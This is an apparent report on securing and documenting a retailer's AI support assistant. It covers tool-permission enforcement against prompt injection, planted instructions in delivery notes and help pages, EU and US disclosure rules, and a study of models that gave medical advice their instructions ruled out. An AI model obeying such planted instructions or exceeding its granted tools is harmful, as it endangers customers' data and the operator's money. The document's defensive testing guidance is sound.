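The check also has to be outside the user's control. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of healthcare agents, notes that a logged-in user can bypass checks in the browser or app by intercepting the traffic, much as outsiders bypassed the chat window of Chipotle's Pepper. The retailer's refund ceiling therefore belongs in the payment system or directly in front of it.

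### What enforcement gains and costs

MiniScope and AgenTRIM both put a layer between the model and its tools, but they decide what to permit in different ways.

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, use the permissions that services such as Gmail and Slack already define. The agent first submits a plan that lists the calls it wants to make. MiniScope then finds the smallest set of permissions that covers the plan by minimising

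Σᵥ cost(v) × xᵥ

Here xᵥ is 1 if the agent gets permission v and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is the number of different calls that v allows. Every call in the plan needs at least one chosen permission that allows it. Suppose an agent needs to look up an order and its delivery. "Read orders" allows 4 different calls, "read deliveries" allows 3, and "read everything in the shop" allows 30. The first two add up to 7, so MiniScope picks them over the third. It asks the user to grant them, then checks each call against what the user granted. The agent never sees the user's real credentials.

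The delay was small. Tasks that combined several applications took 5.23 seconds instead of 4.91, about 7% longer, and the delay was shorter for simpler tasks. When the researchers had GPT-5 choose the permissions instead, the same tasks took 20.5 seconds and cost about 6 cents more each. The commercial models they tried found the smallest set of permissions that was enough for the task only 70–83% of the time.

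Zhu and colleagues measured permissions, delay and the burden on users, but not how many attacks succeeded. They base their security claim on the design, which refuses any call outside the granted permissions. They expect ordinary tasks to be unaffected, since the user can grant whatever the plan requires. But in a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to stop and confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

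The method was also used to examine products already on sale. ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested permissions for 50 kinds of call, but its tools needed only 32. The extra permissions covered changing and deleting emails, although the product was presented as read-only. A buyer can make the same comparison by hand, by listing what the assistant's tools do and what its credentials allow.

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) sorts tools into low-risk ones, which by default only read data, and high-risk ones, which change something. At each step, the agent can use either all the low-risk tools or only the high-risk tools it has just requested. A second model then approves or rejects each high-risk call. That model receives a short summary of the task and its progress, but not the first model's reasoning.

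The researchers tested AgenTRIM with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 629 attacks. The table includes a simpler defence from AgentDojo that chooses the tools for a task before the agent starts work.

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 24.3% | 71.1% | 60.4% |
| Tools chosen at the start | 4.6% | 62.8% | 56.9% |
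| AgenTRIM | 2.3% | 77.1% | 69.2% |

The simple defence gave most of the security, but the agent completed about 8 fewer tasks in every 100. With AgenTRIM, the agent completed more tasks than it did undefended, perhaps because the running summary stopped it from repeating itself. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, AgenTRIM slightly reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, from 67.4% to 66%. AgenTRIM also cost about twice as much and took 8.84 seconds per task instead of 4.92, a delay that customers in a live chat would probably notice.

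Most of the attacks that still worked told the agent to visit a particular website. AgenTRIM treated the tool for this as low-risk because it only reads pages, and the instruction succeeded in about half of its 21 cases. Betser and colleagues say an organisation can label such a tool as high-risk, but they also found that labelling every tool that way made the agent much less useful.

Neither system fits the retailer's situation exactly, because both depend on the user being honest. MiniScope asks the user for permission, and AgenTRIM's second model checks tool calls against the user's request. A customer in the retailer's chat may be trying to cheat, and would then confirm a false refund. The retailer therefore has to set the limits in advance and have its own staff approve exceptions.

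### What tool limits leave open

A model can write harmful or wrong text without using a tool, so limits on tools don't prevent it. In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, a set of controls on medical agents made two kinds of attack less successful on every model, but attackers could still manipulate a diagnosis as easily as before by planting text in the patient's data. Defenders of tool limits reply that filters and training should handle text, which is fair, though neither is fully reliable. The integrator can do somewhat better for statements about the assistant's own actions. If the scaffold writes "we have refunded $18" from the payment record, that message can't report a refund that never happened, although the model might still promise one elsewhere. The payment record doesn't help with other errors, such as a wrong dose of medicine.

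A general tool can undo many narrow limits at once. If the integrator adds a Python interpreter so that the assistant can calculate delivery dates, a program in that interpreter might also read files or contact other computers, even if no other allowed tool can. Blocking particular commands does little, because a programmer can write the same action in many ways. Running the interpreter in an isolated environment with no network connection, no credentials and a time limit would contain most of the damage, though users could still run unrelated code, such as their homework, on the retailer's machine. A tool that only calculates dates would do the job with far less risk.

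Tools that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Microsoft describes an agent with access to email, files, support tickets and program code, where each connection looks low-risk but the agent can combine data from all of them. If the retailer's assistant could also send email, someone might hide an instruction in a delivery note telling it to send the customer's order history to a stranger. The look-up and email tools would both be working as intended. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking for such combinations before launch, including permissions spread across several agents. The assistant's current three tools form only three pairs, which a person can check in an afternoon. Twenty tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so a large product would need software to check them, and someone would still have to decide which combinations are harmful.

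Limits on tools don't control what users do with an answer outside the chat. A customer can copy a program and run it at home, or paste a fake delivery notice into an email. Defenders argue that the retailer's assistant adds little danger because the same person could have used any public chatbot. That is convincing for a sorting exercise in Python, but less so for a scam message that uses the retailer's tone and returns policy. It also doesn't address the case of a parent who trusted medical advice because it came from a shop they know.

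Permissions also grow. In Microsoft's example, a team gives an agent a broad role for reading data because this is quick. Later the team grants it permission to write as well, so that it can fix the problems it finds, and nobody reconsiders the original role. The retailer might raise its refund ceiling to $100 for the Christmas rush and forget to lower it. The remedy is to give temporary permissions an end date, so that the ceiling returns to $20 on January 10 without anyone having to remember. Microsoft also recommends fresh approval whenever the work changes and regular reviews, though reviews depend on someone doing them.

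### Permissions for the retailer's assistant

The limits below are invented but realistic. Each one applies outside the model.

| Channel | Limit | Off-label act it blocks | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order look-up | Read-only; only the verified customer's orders; no street address or payment details | Reading other customers' orders; changing or deleting orders | Someone who gets into an account can ask what the purchases reveal about illness or pregnancy |
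| Help-page search | Read-only; only published pages; no access to the wider internet | Reading internal documents; probing other websites | Coaching a user on which complaints earn a refund; following instructions that someone has planted in a help page |
| Refund | Up to $20; one per order; only to the original payment method; $800 a day in total; staff approve the rest | Large refunds; payments to strangers; splitting one large claim into several small ones | False claims for small amounts on real orders |
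| Chat reply | 50,000 tokens per conversation; a daily cap per account or network address | Long programming jobs at the retailer's expense | Short programs, medical or legal advice, and scam messages |
| Command line, web browser and email | Not connected | Running code, attacking a website or sending messages directly | A user can copy the text and do these things elsewhere |

The daily total matters because a limit on each refund doesn't limit the number of refunds. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* argues for measuring how much damage a successful attack does, its "blast radius", instead of only counting successes. The retailer can estimate this by hand. A false refund costs up to $20, so if people post a working trick online and 1,000 customers use it over a three-day weekend, the retailer could lose $20,000. The daily total would limit that loss to $2,400. But it could also hurt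 honest customers, because if a cheat used it up by noon, every later refund that day would go to staff. The retailer should set the total comfortably above a normal day's refunds and have the system alert someone when refunds reach half of it.

The retailer can test these limits without persuading the model to misbehave. *Bounded Agents* simulated a fully compromised model by inserting the attacker's call directly into the agent's actions. The retailer's tester can similarly send forbidden requests straight to the test copy's checking program: a refund of $20.01, a second refund on the same order, or a look-up of someone else's purchases. Because the rules are fixed, one try at each is usually enough, whereas a test of the model might take 300. Refunds need one more test, in which the tester sends two requests for the same order at the same moment, because the program might approve the second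 before recording the first.

The tester should also send a few dozen genuine requests, because *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging such checks by their wrongful refusals and delays as well as the attacks they stop. If the program rejects a valid $18 refund for the kettle, staff will soon ask someone to loosen the rule.

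## What do the law and purchasing rules require each party to disclose?

The retailer needs to know what the model can do before it can set sensible limits on its assistant. The developer and the integrator usually know more about this than the retailer does, and what they must disclose depends on where the retailer does business. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules, so suppose the retailer also has customers and staff in Ireland.

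*Article 3* of the Act defines a provider as a party that develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The developer is therefore the provider of the model, the integrator is the provider of the support product, and the retailer is normally a deployer. If the retailer commissioned the assistant and runs it under its own brand, it may also be a provider.

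### What the developer must tell the integrator

Under Article 53 of the Act, a developer must give documentation to companies that intend to build systems on its model. The documentation must provide those companies with "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and help them meet their own legal duties. The developer can still protect its trade secrets.

The minimum contents listed in *Annex XII* include the tasks the developer intends the model to perform, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable use policy, the number of parameters, the formats and maximum sizes of inputs and outputs, the licence, and information about the training data. No item covers test scores or abilities outside the intended tasks.

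Article 53 also requires the developer to record the results of the model's evaluation in a second set of documents, which it gives on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If a developer has measured how well its model attacks websites, Annex XII does not require it to tell the integrator.

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, whose documentation rules are in the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025). A developer that doesn't follow the code must show compliance in another adequate way. In 2025 Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so an integrator should check whether the developer of its model has accepted the transparency chapter.

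The code comes with a *Model Documentation Form*, which developers can fill in. These items reveal the most about what a model might be able to do.

| Item | What the developer writes | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | Either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts or prohibits, in about 200 words | Integrators, the AI Office and national authorities |
| Types of system | Either the types the model can go into or those it should not go into, in up to 300 words | Integrators, the AI Office and national authorities |
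| Acceptable use policy | A link or a copy, or a statement that none exists | Integrators, the AI Office and national authorities |
| Training process | The main steps, and what the developer designed the model to do well, in about 400 words | The AI Office and national authorities |
| Scope of the data | Subjects, regions and languages, in about 200 words | The AI Office and national authorities |

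The choice in the first row, between listing intended uses and listing prohibited ones, affects what the integrator learns about the model's other abilities. The form's examples of intended uses include customer support and programming assistance. A developer that lists both tells the integrator that the model can program, but one that lists only prohibited uses can leave programming out because it doesn't prohibit it. The integrator also can't infer much from a prohibition. A developer might forbid medical diagnosis because the model is bad at it, or because the model is good enough that people would rely on it.

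The items about training would be more useful for predicting off-label abilities. If the integrator knew that the training data included a lot of medical text, it would have reason to test the assistant on doses of medicine. But that item is for the authorities only, and the form has no field for test results.

### The 14-day deadline

Under the code, an integrator can ask the developer for additional information, and the developer must supply it if the integrator needs it to understand the capabilities and limitations relevant to its product and to comply with the Act. The developer must answer within a reasonable time, and no later than 14 days after receiving the request except in exceptional circumstances.

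In the fictional record of the retailer's security test, the integrator asked the developer on November 10 whether it had fine-tuned the model to test for hacking ability. The developer had not answered by December 4. If it had signed the transparency chapter and the question qualified, its answer was due by November 24.

It is less certain whether the question qualifies. A developer could object that finding security flaws has nothing to do with customer support. The integrator could reply that it has to decide which tools are safe to connect, which depends on what the model could do with them. The reply seems stronger, especially if the integrator mentions a specific decision in the request: "We are considering giving the assistant a web browser. How did the model score on hacking tests with its safeguards off?" The developer could more easily refuse a general request for everything the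 model can do.

The integrator has the right to ask the developer questions, but the retailer doesn't, so the retailer's contract should oblige the integrator to pass on its questions and share the answers. The integrator may still be unable to share everything, because anyone who receives the documentation has to respect its confidentiality. The code encourages developers to consider publishing the documentation, in whole or in part, but doesn't require them to.

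Article 53 also exempts developers from giving integrators this documentation if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and information on its use. The exemption doesn't cover models powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. A small open model may suit a support desk very well, but its integrator may have to do more of the testing.

The documentation duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, August 2, 2026). Integrators can complain to the AI Office if a developer breaks the rules.

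### What the buyer and its customers are owed

Much less of the Act covers what the integrator must tell the retailer, because most duties between them apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component in certain regulated products, is itself such a product, or has one of the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as recruitment or credit scoring. An assistant that tracks parcels and issues refunds isn't normally high-risk.

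Article 3 defines two terms that determine what the provider of a high-risk system has to consider. The intended purpose is the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Using the retailer's assistant to write Python is misuse in this sense, and since the Chipotle case no integrator could call it unforeseeable.

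The provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of both normal use and foreseeable misuse. Its instructions must warn the deployer of foreseeable circumstances that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a warning about abilities outside the system's intended purpose, but it covers only risks, so the provider needn't list harmless abilities. The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a provider can report performance in full without mentioning anything else the system does well.

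None of this applies to an ordinary support assistant. The retailer's customers have a right to know that they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, but they have no right to know what else it can do.

One new ban depends on a system's capabilities as well as its purpose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, prohibits systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for this, and also other systems that lack reasonable safeguards if their design or capabilities make such output foreseeable and repeatable without significant technical changes. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

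The retailer's assistant writes only text, so the ban on intimate images hardly affects it. But a clothing shop might buy a tool that shows customers wearing its clothes. The supplier can't defend itself by saying it intended the tool only for coats, and the shop should ask how the supplier tested for nudity. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, and covers only a narrow group of harms.

### How a buyer can become the provider

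The retailer's staff can start a high-risk use without any change to the product. Suppose 600 people apply for jobs over Christmas, and a manager asks the integrator's assistant to rank them. A general-purpose model will probably rank all 600 without any caveat. The retailer has tested the assistant on refunds and parcels, but nobody has checked whether it ranks applicants fairly.

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives software that sorts CVs for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use. Under *Article 25*, a company that was only a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three circumstances:

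- it puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Ranking the applicants would fall under the third. Even without altering any code, the retailer would have to manage the system's risks, write technical documentation, check the system against the Act's requirements and register it in an EU database. A firm that bought a support assistant is unlikely to have the staff or information to do this.

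If the retailer becomes the provider, the integrator stops being the provider of that system but must still cooperate with the retailer. Under the July amendment, this cooperation includes, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. These are much closer to what a buyer needs than anything in Annex XII.

The duty to help doesn't apply if the integrator has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. If the contract says so and the retailer ranks applicants anyway, the retailer takes on the provider's duties but has no right under this rule to the integrator's help. Article 25 separately requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and access it needs, but an integrator that has forbidden the use has little reason to sign such an agreement.

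Lawyers worry that companies will become providers by accident. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to screen job applications with Copilot, its office assistant, but a customer's employee does so anyway. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, calls the rule potentially a "massive time bomb". The risk is greatest with a general office assistant, because every employee already has it open. The retailer's support assistant is less tempting to use this way, but its chat window would still accept a pasted CV.

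It is unclear whether one employee acting against instructions would make the company a provider. The retailer can reduce the risk by naming the forbidden uses in its staff rules and restricting access to the assistant, for example by letting managers use it only through the customer chat. The Act, as amended, also requires deployers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, which could sensibly include a short explanation of the rule on becoming a provider.

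### Can a supplier exclude a use in its terms?

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) addresses how an integrator might try to avoid the high-risk rules by advertising its product for all purposes while forbidding its use in recruitment in the small print.

Under the draft, whether a system counts as high-risk depends first on how the provider describes it across all its materials, including contracts, usage policies and advertisements. If they present it as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and don't consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose will include those uses and it will count as high-risk. This applies especially when the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Limits must be clear, concrete and consistent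 across all the materials, so excluding high-risk uses in the terms is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

The table applies this to four versions of the retailer's case. In each one, the retailer uses the assistant to rank job applicants.

| How the integrator presents the assistant | Does it exclude recruitment? | Who is likely to be the provider of the high-risk system? |
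|---|---|---|
| As support for online shops, in every document | Yes, in every document | The retailer, without a right to the integrator's help |
| As support for online shops, in every document | It doesn't mention recruitment | Probably the retailer, with a right to the integrator's help |
| As an assistant for every team, with a demonstration that sorts CVs | Yes, but only in the terms | The integrator |
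| As an assistant for every team | It doesn't mention recruitment | Probably the integrator |

When the integrator is the provider, the retailer remains a deployer. It has lighter duties, but it must still tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them.

The draft makes it harder for a supplier to profit from a model's breadth while leaving the responsibility to its customers. It also gives capabilities some legal weight, because a use is feasible only if the system can perform it. But almost any general-purpose assistant can sort CVs, so a supplier that sells one for office work without mentioning recruitment could unintentionally supply a high-risk system. Article 3 also defines the intended purpose by what the provider has specified, and a court might reject a purpose inferred partly from silence.

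Integrators will probably market their products more narrowly, describing them as support assistants and repeating the exclusions everywhere. The retailer would then know more precisely which uses are permitted, but would learn nothing more about the assistant's capabilities. Consistent exclusions also strengthen the integrator's claim that it owes no help to a customer who ignores them.

### What is final and what is still a draft

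The Commission published the draft guidelines on May 19, 2026. Businesses could comment until July 23, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the planned date for the final version. The Commission appears not to have adopted the final version by late November. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

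The draft refers to separate guidelines on Article 25, which the Commission was still preparing. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, described guidelines on the value chain and on substantial modification as under development in June. These also appear to be unpublished. They should help settle when a deployer changes a system's purpose, and perhaps how clear an exclusion must be to release the integrator from its duty to help.

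The July amendment also postponed the high-risk rules. The dates below come from the amended law and from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

| Rules | Original date | Date as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those documentation rules | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
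| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

If the retailer ranks applicants this Christmas, it therefore won't yet have a provider's duties under the high-risk rules. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems with these uses that are on the market before December 2, 2027 come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. Starting early may not exempt the retailer permanently, because integrators often replace the model inside a product, and it isn't settled which replacements count as substantial modifications. Discrimination and data protection laws already apply to hiring.

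### What US agencies require from vendors

The US federal government relies on its own purchasing contracts to get disclosures from AI vendors. Two memoranda from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tell agencies what to put in those contracts. The memoranda don't bind private buyers, but a retailer can copy the useful parts.

OMB's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI efficiently, M-25-22, encourages agencies to make vendors disclose when they use AI to carry out a contract, since an agency may otherwise not know that it is relying on a model. It also encourages contract terms that require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features or components to a product the agency already uses. But it doesn't cover common commercial products in which AI is only one feature, such as a word processor.

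The retailer would benefit from a similar clause, which could require 30 days' notice of any change to the model, the tools or the refusal settings. That would give the retailer time to repeat its most important tests.

M-26-04, from December 2025, deals specifically with large language models. It carries out an executive order on what the administration calls unbiased AI, which requires models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies have to obtain at least four things from a vendor:

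- an acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, known risks and test results;
- resources that help users work with the product;
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles.

When an agency needs more detail, it can ask about training, evaluations, the controls available to an organisation and changes other companies have made to the model, which would include an integrator's fine-tuning and filters. Under the executive order, vendors can also show neutrality by disclosing documents such as system prompts and evaluations, but agencies should avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

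An American agency may learn more about off-label abilities than a European integrator does from the minimum documentation, because a model card usually reports scores in subjects such as programming, mathematics and medicine. But OMB designed the list to reveal political bias and factual errors, and neither memorandum requires a vendor to look for abilities outside the job. A vendor could provide all four items for a support assistant without having tested whether the assistant can find security flaws.

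### Medical advice from products that are not medical devices

Medicine is a good test of these rules because it already regulates products strictly by their intended use. In the United States, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and many devices need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Some software that supports doctors' decisions is exempt. Among other conditions, it must make recommendations to health professionals and let them review the reasons independently, so that they don't have to rely on the software. FDA guidance from 2022 generally denied the exemption to software that gave a specific directive or advice on an urgent decision.

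Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether two general-purpose models, GPT-4 and Llama-3, would stay within the exemption. They gave the models instructions based on the FDA's criteria and told them to give only advice that would not make them a device. In some tests they added examples of acceptable answers. They then gave the models scenarios from several branches of medicine, asking first about prevention and then about an emergency.

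The models followed the instructions when the question was about prevention. In emergencies, they often gave urgent, specific advice that the instructions ruled out, and adding examples did not reliably prevent this. They also gave such advice when the user posed as a desperate junior doctor who needed to be told directly what to do. Some of the advice, such as giving naloxone for an opioid overdose, suited a bystander, but some, such as putting in an intravenous line, suited only a trained clinician.

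In the study, instructions didn't keep the models inside a legal category. Their advice was clinically appropriate, so the study doesn't show that they were dangerous in these scenarios. Both models are now old and the scenarios were few, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current support assistant would do the same. But they fit the wider evidence that system prompts don't reliably limit what models do. It is also reasonable to argue that a model should break such an instruction when somebody has stopped breathing.

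Regulation by intended use mostly doesn't restrict this behaviour. The FDA can infer a product's intended use from its advertising, its design and the way it is sold, as well as from the company's own description. But under a 2021 rule, an authorised device doesn't acquire a new intended use just because the company knows health professionals use it for something else. Off-label prescribing is treated the same way. A general-purpose model that nobody sells for medicine usually isn't a medical device, so the device rules don't apply to it.

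The same reasoning applies when a parent asks the retailer's assistant how much of a medicine to give a child. If the retailer offers the assistant only for help with orders and returns, one answer about a dose is unlikely to make the assistant a medical device. Adding a button labelled "Ask about your child's medicine" would give it a medical purpose, even though the model is the same and may give the same answer. European law on medical devices also starts from the manufacturer's stated purpose. A device that needs an outside assessment under that law can then count as high-risk under the AI Act.

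Defenders of this approach can point out that nobody could gather clinical evidence for everything a general-purpose model might say. The approach also puts the burden on the company that promotes a use and profits from it. Its weakness is that the parent faces the same risk with or without the button. Weissman and colleagues conclude that models need regulation if hospitals and doctors formally deploy them for clinical work. Such regulation still wouldn't cover a shop whose assistant gives medical advice by accident.

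The retailer can't rely on the medical rules to make anyone test for this, and it shouldn't assume it is legally safe because the assistant isn't a medical device. Other laws, such as those on negligence and consumer protection, may depend more on what harm the retailer could have foreseen. So the retailer should keep questions about doses in its test plan, whatever the product's label, and refer people who ask them to a pharmacist.

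## What should the buyer's written record contain, and who should see it?

The AI Act doesn't require the retailer to record what an ordinary support assistant can do outside its job, and the retailer's suppliers may not document this either. The retailer can keep its own capability record of what it tested, how hard it tried, what it found and what limits are in place. Without this record, much of the knowledge will be lost when whoever ran the tests leaves, and the next manager who wants to add a tool will have to start again.

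### What the existing forms leave out

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page summary with each model, called a model card, giving its version, its intended uses, and test results for different groups of people. The paper's two examples were models that detect smiles in photographs and toxic comments. Neither could do much else, so there was no need to list other abilities on their cards. A model card has a heading for out-of-scope uses, but it is mainly for warnings that the model may work badly, such as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". The retailer's problem, however, is often that the model works well at something nobody bought it for.

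Many of the model cards that developers publish contain little that a buyer could check. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. About three quarters of the cards contained safety information, but often this was only a general disclaimer, such as "may generate harmful content", with no account of how anyone had tested the model or what went wrong. Popular models were no better documented than the others.

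*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers often use the names "model card" and "system card" loosely. Other forms describe a particular use. *Use case cards* proposes a template that covers a system's intended purpose and operation and helps assess its risk level under the AI Act. *AI Cards* (2024) proposes documenting uses in two versions, one for people and one for software. Because these forms start from a system's intended use, they could easily omit a support assistant's ability to write Python.

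Companies that sell AI agents disclose even less about their testing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents, using public information as of the end of 2025. It checked eight kinds of safety information for each agent and found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries. Only four agents had their own system card, and all four came from companies that also develop the underlying model. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), had also found plenty of information about capabilities but little about safety.

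The 2025 index excludes specialised products like the retailer's assistant, but it covers platforms on which businesses build their own agents, such as HubSpot's Breeze. HubSpot can't foresee every use of these agents, so customers are often in the best position to test and document the finished product, even though they can't inspect the underlying model.

### What to write down

A good record lets somebody who wasn't there repeat the tests and see when the results no longer apply, so it needs the model's exact version and settings. In August 2026, the name "GPT-5.6 Luna" covered two versions. According to OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* (2026), ChatGPT received a new version that month, while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July version. OpenAI also ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which accounts for most use, and its capability tests at the highest. A buyer who copied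 a score without the month and setting could be describing a model that none of its customers use.

The retailer should also note the version of the system prompt, the tools and any filters. Hosted models can change without a new version number, so *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recommends logging the time of each test as well as the model's name.

The record next describes the job and the product's users, which together show which abilities are off-label. It then sorts the results into the three layers of ability, because different people act on each layer. The support manager needs to know what customers can get the assistant to do, while whoever approves new tools needs to know what the model could do with those tools.

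For each ability, the tester records the method and the effort: how many different requests, how many tries at each, the token budget, the tools, the hours of work, and whether anyone fine-tuned the model. Published results often lack these details. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting, such as the maximum length of an answer, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model and measure. Where a developer and an outside organisation had reported the same test, the developers gave none of these settings and the outside organisations gave only 16.6%.

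*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers should report about tests for chemical and biological dangers. Two of its requirements would suit a shop equally well. The report should state which safeguards were on during the test. It should also include a sample question, with a note on whether it is typical, so that a reader can judge whether the tester asked for something difficult.

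The record needs an uncertainty range for each result and a list of what nobody tested. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues point out in *EvalCards* (2025) that a claim to support many languages doesn't show which ones anyone evaluated. If the retailer tested only in English, it should write that down, or a reader may assume the limits on medical advice also work in Polish.

The record also needs evidence that the limits are enforced. A $20 limit on refunds is only a policy until someone has requested $20.01 and seen the checking program refuse it. *Policy Cards* (2025) proposes writing such rules in a form that software can read, with each action allowed, denied or referred to a person. If the checking program read the refund limit from the record, the written limit would be less likely to differ from the one enforced.

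Finally, the record gives the date of the next review and the name of an owner who has the authority to switch off a tool. If all of this seems like too much work, a shop with five employees could start with the model version, the job, its five tests and the list of what it didn't test. Reuel and colleagues designed their own form so that people could leave parts blank, because long checklists take effort and have not caught on widely.

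### How to word a finding

Suppose a tester asks the retailer's assistant for malware, which is software designed to do harm, and gets none. "The assistant cannot write malware" would be the wrong conclusion, because no number of failed requests can establish it. A better entry is:

> On December 1, we sent 10 requests for malware through the chat window, three times each, in new conversations of up to 50,000 tokens. The assistant refused all 30. We did not remove the system prompt, add tools or fine-tune the model.

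The first sentence alone would mislead a reader, because all 30 failures were refusals. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), which is about online content moderation, recommends distinguishing between a finding, no finding, and an uninformative result, and setting the boundaries between them before looking at the data. The retailer could decide in advance that a test with fewer than 30 genuine attempts is uninformative about ability. The malware test would then be uninformative, as would the earlier test on practice websites, which had 7 genuine attempts.

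Even 30 genuine failures can rule out only fairly high success rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) measures the strength of a run of failures by how well it distinguishes one success rate from another half as high. Thirty failures are about five times as likely if the true rate is 5% as if it is 10%. But they are only about 1.5% more likely at a rate of 0.05% than at 0.1%, so they provide almost no evidence about rare successes. A single success is about twice as likely at 0.1% as at 0.05%, which makes it stronger evidence about a rare ability than a thousand failures.

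The number of different requests also belongs in the entry, as in "not observed in 30 requests with ten tries each" rather than "not observed in 300 tries." Those 300 tries cover only 30 wordings, and as many as 10% of other wordings might still work.

McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to state which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether they chose those scores before the test. The retailer could write before testing that it will keep the refund limit at $20 if even one of 300 tries produces a forbidden refund. That would make it harder to dismiss such a refund as a fluke.

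### The retailer's record

The entries below are invented. The results cover everyday use and four of the eight abilities in the retailer's test plan. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals.

| Ability | Layer | Method and effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday support | What the product does as deployed | Read 200 conversations from November | 196 about orders, deliveries or returns; 3 poems; 1 question about medicine |
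| Helping a user get a refund that the policy forbids | What a user can get it to do | 30 requests, ten tries each, on the test copy | Not observed; below about 1% for these requests, but up to 10% of other wordings might work |
| Advising on doses of medicine | What a user can get it to do | 30 requests, ten tries each, on the test copy | Gave a dose in 24 tries, all from 4 requests; 5 doses were wrong; 5–30% of similar requests might get a dose |
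| Repairing short programs | What a user can get it to do | 26 programs, one try each, through the live assistant | 3 repaired (4–29%) |
| Repairing short programs | What the model could do with changes | The same 26 programs, no system prompt, higher reasoning setting, Python interpreter | 22 repaired (66–94%) |
| Finding security flaws | What a user can get it to do | 26 practice websites, one try each | Uninformative: 19 refusals and 7 failures |

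| Other entries | |
|---|---|
| Version and settings | Small general-purpose model, version of October 14, 2026; low reasoning setting; system prompt 12; order look-up, help-page search and refund tools |
| Job and users | Questions about orders, deliveries and returns, and refunds up to $20; anyone can open the chat window |
| Not tested | Fine-tuning; languages other than English; conversations over 50,000 tokens; messages sent to the server without the chat window |
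| Limits and evidence | On December 2, the checking program refused a refund of $20.01, a second refund on one order, and a look-up of another customer's order. Nobody has tested the $800 daily total. |
| Decisions | Filter questions about doses and refer users to a pharmacist. Assume that the model can find security flaws, and don't connect a browser or command line. |
| Owner | Head of customer support |
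| Next review | March 1, 2027, or earlier if anything below changes: model, settings, prompt, tools or token limit |

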